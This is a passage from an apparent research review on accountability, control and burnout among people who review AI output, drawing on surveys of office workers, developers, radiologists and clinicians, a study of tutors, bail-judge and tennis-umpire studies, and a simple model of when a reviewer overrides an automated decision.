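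| Selectable actions | Autonomy, flight 1 | Autonomy, flight 9 | Meaning, flight 1 | Meaning, flight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| Two | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.18 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.43 |

After one flight the groups were fairly close. By the ninth, people with a single action felt less autonomy and found the work less meaningful, while both ratings had risen in the other groups. The differences are modest, well under one point, but they appeared within about ten minutes of interaction with the system. A real overseer might do the job for years, so the effect could grow, though it could also level off.

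The people with one action also found the task less taxing than those with four or six, decided faster and crashed less often, since the AI always left them the right answer. They were no less motivated. This looks much more like Karasek's passive job than his high-strain one, because the work is easy and increasingly pointless.

A reviewer held accountable for outcomes she can't control may become detached rather than distressed. If she decides that the outcomes have nothing to do with her, she may escape the worry that Maslach and colleagues expect in people who care about results they can't deliver. But mental distance from the job is one of the three marks of burnout. A reviewer who had stopped caring whether the decisions were right could appear healthy in a survey that measured only tension or exhaustion.

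The experiment cannot show whether detachment protected anyone. In the questionnaire, participants also answered questions about whether they felt stressed, tired or disconnected from the task, and how much they were to blame for the crash, but neither paper reports the answers. The researchers have published their data, so others could look for them there.

Feeling responsible is also different from expecting to be held to account. Nobody could sue or dismiss the drone overseers, and no claimant was waiting for an explanation. A reviewer with no real choice may believe that a bad decision was not her doing and still worry about the investigation. The bankers who had to explain automated refusals knew that the software had made the decision, but customers still came to them. Detachment removes guilt more easily than it removes the threat of punishment, so it should protect people best in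 jobs where blame seldom has consequences.

Some workers respond by taking back control. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and others of loan officers who entered applicants' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to get the results they wanted.

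## What is known about strain among people who review AI output?

Most of the evidence that accountability causes strain comes from studies of people who do not check automated decisions. Researchers have recently begun to study people who work with AI, and several found more fatigue or burnout among those who use or check it most. None has reported measures of both accountability and control, so nobody yet knows whether accountability without control causes reviewers' fatigue or burnout.

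### "AI brain fry"

The most widely reported result comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Harvard Business Review, March 2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. They asked whether the workers had ever had mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slow decisions and headaches.

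We can learn little about reviewers from that question because it doesn't separate using AI from overseeing it. People answering it also have to judge whether AI caused their tiredness, which they may not be able to do.

In the survey, workers whose AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than workers whose tools needed little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Oversight was the most tiring way of using AI in the survey. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of high oversight and an agent doing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight.

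These percentages are differences in scores, not shares of workers. If the low-oversight group had averaged 2.5 on a five-point fatigue scale, for example, the high-oversight group would have averaged 2.8. Other differences were larger. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* reports that workers who felt their employer valued work-life balance had 28% lower fatigue scores.

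Bedard and colleagues interpret survey answers about monitoring and workload to suggest that oversight and a growing workload together enlarge a worker's "sphere of accountability", since she must attend to more outcomes in the same time. The reported results don't measure whether anyone would blame her for an error or whether she could reject the AI's output. In Karasek's terms, the survey shows that oversight is demanding.

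Marketing staff reported the most brain fry, at about 26%, and legal and compliance staff the least, at 5% or 6% depending on the press account. This fits poorly with the idea that accountability alone causes this fatigue, because lawyers and compliance officers probably have more to fear from an undetected error than most marketers do. But they may also use AI less, and a survey of this size is unlikely to include many of them.

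The researchers distinguish brain fry from burnout. They say burnout measures focus on physical and emotional distress, whereas brain fry comes from overloading attention, working memory and the ability to direct one's thinking. In the survey, people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. Handing over dull work may therefore make a job more bearable even if checking the results is tiring.

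Brain fry may also pass quickly. A finance director who could no longer tell whether their work made sense came back to it the next day. Repeated fatigue could develop into burnout, but the researchers surveyed people only once, in January 2026, so they could not see whether it did. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their job, compared with 25% of the others. Some of those with brain fry may have been unhappy at work before they had any AI to oversee.

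BCG has a commercial interest in the subject. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* notes that the firm advises on AI transformation projects and that all the data are self-reports. It is hard to say which way the commercial interest would bias the results, because a consultancy can sell help with both adopting AI and the problems that adoption causes.

Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person US technology firm for eight months and found that AI tools increased employees' workload, which then led to more burnout, according to Rogelberg. Employees processed more information and had less of a boundary between work and the rest of their lives. This strain is closer to burnout than to a day of mental fog, but the explanation is again workload.

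### When review becomes most of the work

In May 2026 Tate and Yang, information management researchers in New Zealand, described a split between "content creators" and "content reviewers" in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. Creators prompt an AI to write proposals and reports. Reviewers, who are experts in the subject, must fix the errors, remove invented statements and give the final endorsement. Tate and Yang write that creators used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft, but that reviewers now do more than 80%.

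A reviewer's share of the work can rise fourfold without her spending any more time on each report. Suppose a report used to take its writer eight hours and its reviewer two. If an AI cuts the writer's time to half an hour and the reviewer still needs two hours, her share of the total time rises from 20% to 80%.

The number of reports would overwhelm the reviewer. The writer can now produce 16 reports in the eight hours that one used to take, and those 16 need 32 hours of review. Each one may also take longer to check if the writer does not know the subject. Tate and Yang say that reviewers then sometimes have to "let it go".

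Tate and Yang also report burnout, dissatisfaction and frequent resignations among experts whose employers expect too much of them. The evidence is very thin. Their article is a comment piece that draws on a panel discussion for business students and on conversations with organisations. They do not state how many organisations or reviewers were involved, and they give no burnout scores or turnover rates. They also did not measure accountability or control.

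Tate and Yang's description is still valuable because it covers real reviewers who are accountable for the result. It also suggests how strain could become harder to detect. Tate and Yang expect that if exhausted experts resign, junior colleagues will replace them and approve AI-generated work more readily. A later survey of that department might then find less burnout and worse reviewing.

### "Botsitting"

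In a much larger survey, *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) asked 6,000 office workers how many hours they spend making AI output usable. Many articles repeat their term for this, "botsitting". The survey ran in the United States, Britain and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. All respondents worked at least 30 hours a week, mostly on a computer.

AI users spent an average of 6.4 hours a week botsitting, according to the report. It also gives a multiplier for how strongly each activity was associated with feeling "worn out" by AI.

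| Activity | Hours a week | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Finding and fixing its mistakes | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The multipliers appear to apply to each additional 10% of AI time. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that workers who spent 10% more of their AI time debugging were 40% more likely to feel worn out. For supervising output, the activity most like review, the increase was about 10%. This seems to conflict with the BCG survey, which found that oversight was the most tiring use of AI. The two surveys may divide the work differently, since someone who monitors an AI closely usually also has to deal with the mistakes she finds.

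Supervising took 2.2 hours a week, less than 6% of a 40-hour week. The benefits caseworker who signs off 120 decisions a day reviews all the time, so the effect on her could be much larger. It could also be different in kind, because an office worker who checks her own AI draft chose the task and can usually throw the draft away, whereas the caseworker has to deal with every file that arrives.

Hinds and colleagues asked workers whom they blamed when AI-generated work failed, and 40% blamed the AI while 29% blamed themselves. These answers show how workers explain failures, but the study did not measure felt accountability, meaning whether workers expect a manager to hold them to account.

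The survey question closest to control in Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) was about information. Half of the workers whose AI tools lacked important context felt worn out by AI, compared with 18% of those whose tools had it. This result concerns information that the AI lacks, whereas a reviewer without control can't see what she needs to judge the output. A worker whose tool lacks context may know exactly which version of a spreadsheet is final and be tired of explaining it to the software.

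The finding also suits the survey's sponsor, Glean, which owns Hinds and colleagues' institute and sells AI software meant to supply this kind of context from a company's own data. The researchers controlled for role, industry and intensity of AI use, but they relied on people's own estimates of their time. They plan to follow the patterns over time, which could show whether botsitting comes before exhaustion.

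Some of the checking involved in botsitting is part of doing the work well, not a sign of trouble. People who said that AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for people who had gained least.

### Developers with and without authority

Software developers increasingly check code written by AI. In *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025) surveyed 442 developers about their workload, pressure from their employer to use AI, autonomy, opportunities to learn, and burnout. They found that AI adoption was associated with more burnout because it increased job demands, while autonomy and learning resources were associated with less burnout.

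One developer wrote that they could "move mountains of work" with AI but were losing their passion for it. That sounds more like the mental distance of burnout than cognitive fatigue.

Feng and colleagues also came closer than anyone else to asking about accountability without control. One of their questions about autonomy was whether people had "sufficient authority to deal with the responsibilities" of their work. A developer who is accountable for AI-written code but can't delay its release would presumably say no. But the answers were combined into a general autonomy score with answers to other questions, such as whether people could influence how they did their tasks. A "no" could also come either from a developer with heavy responsibilities and little authority or from one who merely wants more say.

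Feng and colleagues did not separately measure accountability for results. They asked whether developers' performance evaluations depended on how effectively they used AI, but a developer can be accountable for using a tool without being accountable for its errors. They also write that resources "mitigate" the harm from AI adoption, which suggests buffering, meaning that adoption does less harm to people with more resources. But their hypothesis was only that resources are associated with burnout, which would also be true if resources reduced burnout by the same amount regardless of AI adoption.

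The survey collected data only once and recruited largely through open-source software communities, and 90% of respondents were men. Its short burnout scale included a question about job security, so developers who fear that AI will replace them could score higher on burnout without being exhausted.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Only one of these studies followed people in a job that was clearly oversight. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (October 2026) described three months with the eight tutors of a university statistics course. The course's 159 students used an AI assistant to work through exercises. As part of their ordinary job, the tutors later read anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how the AI should have behaved. Each had to review at least five conversations a week. Students had 2,493 interactions with the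 AI during the period, so the tutors skipped most of them.

A researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings, and the team held workshops after six and twelve weeks. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires. Because only eight people took part, the researchers relied mainly on what the tutors said and did not run statistical tests.

The tutors found the work repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They also could not tell whether their feedback did anything. The lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students, and the researchers used it to change the AI's instructions only once, in the ninth week.

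The tutors also didn't know exactly what they should look for. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen could not have solved this, because someone in charge of the course had to decide how the AI should behave.

Even so, the tutors rated the work as mostly autonomous and tolerable. They could choose how to review and what to aim for, and the workload was manageable. But they objected that their time was spent on the wrong things. One said the task didn't feel like a tutor's job, since tutors are there to help students.

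In the ninth week the researchers also changed the interface, for instance by letting tutors choose which conversations to read and discuss them with each other. Most tutors then felt more competent but were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. Their questionnaire answers did not always match what they said in the workshops, where they complained a great deal about boredom. In the questionnaires, they rated oversight about as stimulating as the rest of their tutoring.

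The study shows that job autonomy scores can be misleading as a measure of control. The tutors scored high on autonomy, but the questions covered only their freedom to decide the order of tasks, make decisions and work independently. Their feedback reached the AI once in three months. They had little causal power, as Sterz and colleagues define it, because their actions rarely changed what the system did.

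The tutors tolerated the work, but this neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that accountability without control causes burnout, because they may have had little to answer for. Faas and colleagues did not measure accountability, and they describe no penalty for a tutor who missed a bad answer. The stakes were also low, since a misleading hint about a statistics exercise does far less harm than a wrongly stopped benefit payment.

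The tutors' boredom is not evidence for it either. Repetitive work with no visible effect is dull whether or not anyone is accountable for it, and the researchers did not measure burnout. Reviewing was also a small part of the tutors' job, and they could find meaning in teaching. The study is better evidence of what Karasek's model calls a passive job, which leaves people more discontented than exhausted.

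### Radiologists who use AI

Radiologists are legally accountable for their work, since a patient can sue over a missed tumour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals in 2023, with a response rate of 89%. They used a standard 22-question inventory to compare burnout among the 3,017 who used AI regularly or consistently to interpret images with burnout among those who used it rarely or never.

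About 43% of the AI users met the definition of burnout, compared with 37% of the others. But the AI users also worked longer hours and read more images each day. When Liu and colleagues weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the rates became 40.9% and 38.6%.

They summarised the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of burnout are the share of people who have it divided by the share who do not, and the ratio compares the odds in the two groups. The weighted shares give:

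(0.409 / 0.591) / (0.386 / 0.614) ≈ 1.10

Liu and colleagues' main estimate was higher, an odds ratio of 1.20, because their model made further adjustments. Starting from a burnout rate of 38.6%, that ratio would mean a rate of about 43% among AI users. The gap linked to AI is therefore roughly two to four people in every hundred, in a profession where about 40 were burned out anyway.

The odds of burnout were higher for radiologists who used AI consistently than for those who used it regularly. The difference was mainly in emotional exhaustion. Only the consistent users also scored higher on depersonalisation, the burnout inventory's term for the mental distance that burnout creates. AI use was associated with considerably more burnout among radiologists who disliked or distrusted the technology than among those who accepted it.

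Low control does not easily explain these results. AI users were slightly more likely than non-users to say they had autonomy, and more likely to feel that their opinions counted at work (60% versus 52%). Liu and colleagues adjusted for these answers, but did not report whether AI use did more harm to radiologists who had little control. The study did not measure accountability, or whether radiologists knew when the AI was likely to be wrong. Its questions about control covered the job in general, not the power to disagree with the AI.

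Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnout may come before AI use. An exhausted radiologist has a good reason to try software meant to save time, and a hospital may buy AI because its staff have too many scans to read.

A second Chinese study found the opposite, according to *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026), which reviews both. Fang and colleagues surveyed radiologists and technicians at 68 public hospitals and found that radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. Both results could be true, since Liu and colleagues asked how often people used AI, while Fang and colleagues looked at how long they had used it. Radiologists may adapt after a difficult start. Those whom AI made miserable may also have stopped using it or left, leaving mostly contented people among the long-term users.

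Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is limited and inconclusive. They also argue that AI could add to burnout by taking away radiologists' autonomy while leaving them liable. They cite a survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist alone to take legal responsibility if an AI system contributed to a bad outcome, and another 41% expected the radiologist to share it with the manufacturer. In another survey, over half of the breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

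Parikh and Lexa add that some radiologists now write a statement in their reports explaining why they disagree with the AI when it flags a harmless finding. Writing these statements slows radiologists down and may breed resentment. The statements are very similar to the caseworker's written justification for an override. But Parikh and Lexa offer no data connecting them with burnout. The surveys support separate parts of their argument, and nobody has tested the whole argument.

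### When clinicians check AI and feel better

Some clinicians who check AI output every day report less burnout since they began using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers 263 physicians and other practitioners at six American health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share of those in outpatient clinics who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

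That study had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain part of the fall. Randomised trials give better evidence. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, one trial found that scribes cut time spent on notes by about 9.5% and reduced burnout somewhat. The scribes also made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct. Two other randomised trials also found less exhaustion or burnout.

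Not every study of AI scribes has found that they reduce burnout. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in one medical group where heavy users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, but burnout did not change significantly.

These clinicians have much more control than the caseworker. A physician heard the patient, so she can recognise an invented symptom, and she can rewrite the draft as she likes. She probably also remains accountable for the note, so she has both accountability and control. Her lower burnout fits the prediction, but it may have nothing to do with control, because the scribe also relieved her of a task that many doctors hate. The result does show that checking AI output need not make a job worse overall.

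### The missing study

The research on AI users and overseers contains most of the measures needed to test the prediction, but no study has put them together.

| Study | Design | Accountability | Control | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedard and colleagues | One survey, 1,488 workers | Inferred from oversight and workload | None reported | Yes, and mental fatigue |
| Tate and Yang | Panel and conversations | Not measured | Not measured | Described, not measured |
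| Hinds and colleagues | One survey, 6,000 workers | Only whom workers blamed | Only whether AI had the context it needed | Feeling "worn out" |
| Feng and colleagues | One survey, 442 developers | Not measured separately | Autonomy, including authority | Four questions |
| Faas and colleagues | Three months, 8 tutors | Not measured | Autonomy | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | One survey, 6,726 radiologists | Not measured | General autonomy and influence | Standard inventory |

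A proper test would follow people whose main job is to review automated decisions, and would measure accountability, authority, information and burnout in each of them at least twice. Hall and colleagues' surveys of accountability and autonomy in other jobs provide a model for part of it. The researchers could then estimate an equation such as this one:

Later burnout = a + g × Earlier burnout + b × Demands + e × Accountability − c × Authority − h × Information − f × (Accountability × Authority) − k × (Accountability × Information)

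Including earlier burnout would help separate reviewers who became exhausted from those who already were. Time pressure would count as one of the demands. As in the earlier equation for accountability, a positive f would mean that control, here authority, reduces the harm. A positive k would mean that information reduces it too.

The study would need to be large. If the true interaction were only 0.05 on a standardised scale, researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it would need roughly this many people:

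(2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100

To have that chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance, the true effect must lie 2.8 standard errors from zero. Liu and colleagues surveyed more than twice as many radiologists, so a sample of this size is feasible, though keeping people in a study for a year or more is harder than surveying them once.

The tutors' high autonomy scores show why researchers should supplement questionnaires with records of what reviewers can actually do: whether an override takes effect, how long it takes to justify, and which parts of a case the reviewer can see. Researchers should also measure both exhaustion and mental distance, and contact people who have left, since they may be the most burned out.

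Even this study could not fully rule out other differences between reviewers with much authority and those with little. An employer about to change its override rules could help by introducing the new rules to its teams in random order. One of the AI scribe trials used a staggered design of this kind. In a benefits office, researchers could compare caseworkers who can already override a decision without a written justification with colleagues still waiting for the change. Both groups would remain accountable for the same kinds of error.

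## Does accountability make reviewers check harder or approve by default?

A reviewer who fears blame can protect herself by checking more carefully, so that fewer errors get past her, or by making whichever decision would be easier to defend if it turned out wrong. Agreeing with the system because that is easier to defend is called defensive approval. Experiments show that accountability can lead people to check carefully or to choose the more defensible option, and sometimes to do both. The best field evidence for defensive approval comes from bail judges, but their motives are mostly inferred from what they did.

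### When accountability improves judgment

Critics of US intelligence called for more accountability after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers replied in a 2011 National Academies book that accountability is "no panacea". Tetlock was blunter in a 2017 interview with Government Executive: "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

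The standard account of when it does help comes from Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of the experiments up to that time. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that:

- has views they do not know
- cares about accuracy
- is more interested in how they decided than in the particular result
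- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

The effect of accountability depends largely on timing and uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what her audience thinks has to prepare for objections from any side, which Tetlock called pre-emptive self-criticism. If she knows the audience's view, she can move towards it. If she has already committed herself, she tends to spend her effort justifying what she did.

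The benefits caseworker's accountability meets few of these conditions. She can tell from her quota and the system's recommendation what the office expects. An auditor who opens a file a year later will ask about a decision she has already made, probably because it turned out badly. She does know in advance that an audit is possible, which is in her favour. But most participants in these experiments made judgments without an automated recommendation, so applying the conditions to her is an inference.

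Accountability can also make decisions worse. The review by Hall, Frink and Buckley cites studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) similarly argue in *Over-Accountability* that government officials may choose what will look right to the people judging them instead of what they believe is right.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

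An employer can hold a reviewer accountable for how she reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). If the caseworker approves a wrongful refusal, she is in trouble under outcome accountability even if nothing in the file revealed the error. Under process accountability, her manager would ask whether she had checked what she could.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability has usually worked better than outcome accountability in laboratory studies. People who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities more accurately and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. One proposed reason is that they felt safe as long as their methods were defensible, whereas people judged on outcomes became so stressed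 that their thinking grew rigid. Outcome accountability also gives people no guidance on how to find the right answer.

The advantage depends on the task. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to judge a pattern as a whole. Checking a benefit calculation may be more like the analytical tasks, and reading a scan more like the pattern tasks.

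Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures the evaluator would approve of, so they had to think about what was generally defensible. Employees usually do know, because the organisation has written the procedures down. They can follow an approved procedure that works badly and then say they did everything required. Under process accountability, a reviewer could do no more than tick every box on a checklist.

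Even the wording of a request may matter. "We ask that you explain" suggests that a person has something to contribute, while "you will be required to explain" sounds like an accusation. The caseworker's override form is worded like the second, and she has to fill it in only when she disagrees with the system. Because the office examines her reasoning only then, agreeing is the easiest way for her to avoid questions about how she decided.

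### Can accountability reduce automation bias?

People over-rely on automation even when they have no reason to fear blame. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They steered, watched a set of gauges, and pressed buttons at certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

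The aid failed to give an alert in six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it in 3.92 of the six on average. Almost a quarter followed it in all six.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They responded correctly to more events overall than the students without it, 88.7 against 83.7, so relying on the aid was worthwhile on average.

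In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less of it. This is good evidence that accountability can make people check harder, but in a task like this, people can find the error by looking at the instruments. The caseworker has no comparably reliable way to check, because she cannot see how the system reached its decision. If her manager asks only about her quota, she also isn't accountable for accuracy or overall performance.

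The results for professionals were weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots in airline-style automated cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. Perhaps the experiment added little to the accountability pilots already have for every flight. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so it may be that conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more.

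### A model of the override decision

We can use a simple model to work out when blame should lead a reviewer to approve. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the system is wrong about a case. She expects blame F if she approves an error and blame O if she overrides a correct output, and overriding takes effort c. F, O and c are in the same arbitrary units.

Expected cost of approving = p × F

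Expected cost of overriding = (1 − p) × O + c

She overrides when approving would cost her more, which rearranges to:

p > (O + c) / (F + O)

| Situation | F | O | c | She overrides if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for both mistakes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| More blame for overriding, plus effort | 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.86 |
| More blame for missing an error | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.29 |

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for a wrong approval and a wrong override, she acts on her best guess. If a wrong override would bring enough extra blame, she would approve a decision she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong, which is defensive approval. If a wrong approval would bring enough extra blame, she would override a decision she thinks is 70% likely to be right. The blame she expects for a wrong approval can be low even in an office that punishes errors harshly, because some errors are never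 discovered. If an approved error would bring 10 units of blame but only 40% of errors are discovered, she expects 4 units.

The best threshold for claimants depends on how much each mistake harms them. If wrongful approvals and wrongful overrides are equally harmful, the best threshold is 0.50. If wrongly stopping someone's payments is much worse than wrongly continuing them, the threshold should be lower when the system recommends stopping them.

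The calculation changes if she has no information about individual cases and knows only that the system is wrong 5% of the time. Then p is 0.05 for every file. That is below all three thresholds, so she approves all 120 files, including about six that are wrong. Even a reviewer who faced no unfair penalties would do the same, because overriding a file at random would be a mistake 19 times out of 20.

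Her employer might respond by punishing missed errors more severely. Ignoring effort, the penalty for a missed error (F) would have to be more than 19 times the penalty for overriding a correct file (O) before she overrode anything. She would then override all 120 files, about 114 of them correct. Blame can move an uninformed reviewer from approving everything to overriding everything, but it cannot help her identify the six files that are wrong.

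With some information, blame starts to matter. Imagine a warning sign, such as a missing document, that appears in 60% of wrong decisions and 1% of correct ones. When she sees it:

p = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76

She would now override if she were blamed equally for overrides and missed errors, or more for missed errors, but not if she were blamed more for overrides. If the sign also appeared in 5% of correct decisions, p would be only about 0.39, and she would override only if she were blamed more for missed errors.

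When overriding has serious consequences for the reviewer, neither sign would change what she does, so she has no reason to look for them. Defensive approval could turn into not checking at all. After a few months, she might not know which files were wrong, and an auditor would attribute her approvals to carelessness rather than fear.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the reviewer's concern for claimants. A reviewer who cares about them suffers when she approves an error even if nobody finds out, which has the same effect as a higher F. She is also unlikely to make an explicit calculation, though she may learn from experience which decisions get her into trouble.

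### Why disagreeing may feel risky

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive thresholds of the same form for a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost, J. Releasing someone who commits a crime or misses a court date has another, R. They add a personal loss, D, that the judge suffers only if she makes a mistake after going against the algorithm. If the algorithm recommends release, she jails the defendant only when the probability of a bad outcome exceeds:

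(J + D) / (J + R + D)

With J and R both at 10 and no extra loss, the threshold is 0.50. An extra loss of 10 raises it to 0.67. The judge may know something important about the defendant that the algorithm doesn't, but she will now act on it less often, so the court loses some of the benefit of having a judge.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest an institutional and a psychological source for the extra loss. Going against a recommendation may trigger an audit or a public backlash. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a recommendation may set the point from which they measure a loss. If so, a judge could be too reluctant to disagree even when nobody would punish her for it, and an employer that removed every penalty for overriding recommendations would solve only part of the problem.

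The article does not test this theory on real judges. It suggests one test, which is to use an algorithm that sometimes gives no recommendation, leaving the judge nothing to deviate from. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding advice in uncertain cases could improve decisions, even though it discards some information.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky law made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Kentucky judges decide by telephone, often within a few minutes, whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. A court officer could already tell them whether a simple points system rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began to recommend release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but it did not change how it calculated risk.

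Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases and found that lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50%, relative to high-risk ones, after a law introduced recommendations alongside the existing risk ratings. The ratings were already available, so the recommendations should have had no effect if judges used algorithms only for information. However, the law also made it compulsory to discuss the ratings, which may explain part of the rise, as Albright estimated that judges had previously used them in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

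In a further check, lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a judge hardly needs a rating to see that they are low risk.

If a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. Albright thinks the recommendation let judges share the blame for a bad release with the state. This made following the recommendation safer, which corresponds to a lower F in the override model.

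The results fit that explanation, but Albright did not measure fear of blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the law's intent. Others may have taken it as a sign that they had been too strict. A caseworker is unlikely to give her office's software the same respect.

The judges also did not follow the recommendation by default. Before the change, only 32% of all defendants received lenient bail, while the new recommendation covered about 90%. Even if the share receiving lenient bail had risen by 50%, judges would still have required money in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it. Overriding the recommendation took almost no effort, since judges could give the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Kentucky therefore shows that a recommendation can shift decisions considerably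 without determining them, at least where disagreeing is easy.

Other evidence is more directly about motives. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to cope with competing institutional pressures. Albright also describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Officials who remember such a case have a reason to follow the score even when they disagree with it.

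### Checking harder and changing the type of mistake

Tennis umpires both checked harder and approved by default when their own calls came under review. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, could overrule the umpire. The machine checked the person, the reverse of the usual review job, but this let researchers measure every mistake.

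*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared calls before and after the change. The umpires' mistake rate fell by 8% for balls that landed within 100 mm of the line. But they also became more reluctant to call close balls out, and their mistake rate rose by 34% for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line.

The two mistakes had different consequences. When an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and nobody can restart the point from where it was. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay it or award it to the challenger, often in front of angry players and spectators. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires came to care 37% more about this mistake. If an umpire had previously cared equally about both, he would now call a ball out only when at least 58% sure, instead of 50%:

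1.37 / (1 + 1.37) ≈ 0.58

The tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during this period, so embarrassment seems to have been enough to change their decisions. The umpires had a clear view of the ball and quickly found out after a challenge whether they were right. A caseworker usually has neither advantage, so she may not become more accurate, but she probably has the same incentive to avoid the more embarrassing mistake.

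### When reviewers intervene too much

Reviewers protecting themselves intervene too often when missing an error brings more blame than overriding a correct output. Different outputs may also push the same reviewer in different directions. Mock jurors were especially hard on a radiologist who dismissed bleeding that an AI had found, which gives radiologists a reason to accept the AI's doubtful findings but to recheck scans it marks as clear.

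Some reviewers intervene badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of bail judges in one American court system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges chose their overrides no better than they would have at random. A manager might have taken frequent overrides by these judges as a sign of healthy independence.

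The judges may have overridden the algorithm because they trusted their own impressions too much or were prejudiced, though, rather than to avoid blame. If they were avoiding blame, most of their overrides should have been decisions to jail people whom the algorithm would have released, since the public punishes that choice least.

Outcome accountability might encourage this kind of intervention. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people accountable for the accuracy of their judgments relied less on a rule the researchers had given them. Patil and colleagues see a possible benefit, because people may find something better than the standard rule. But when the rule is more accurate than the person, looking for something better means overriding correct answers.

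### Deference without any blame

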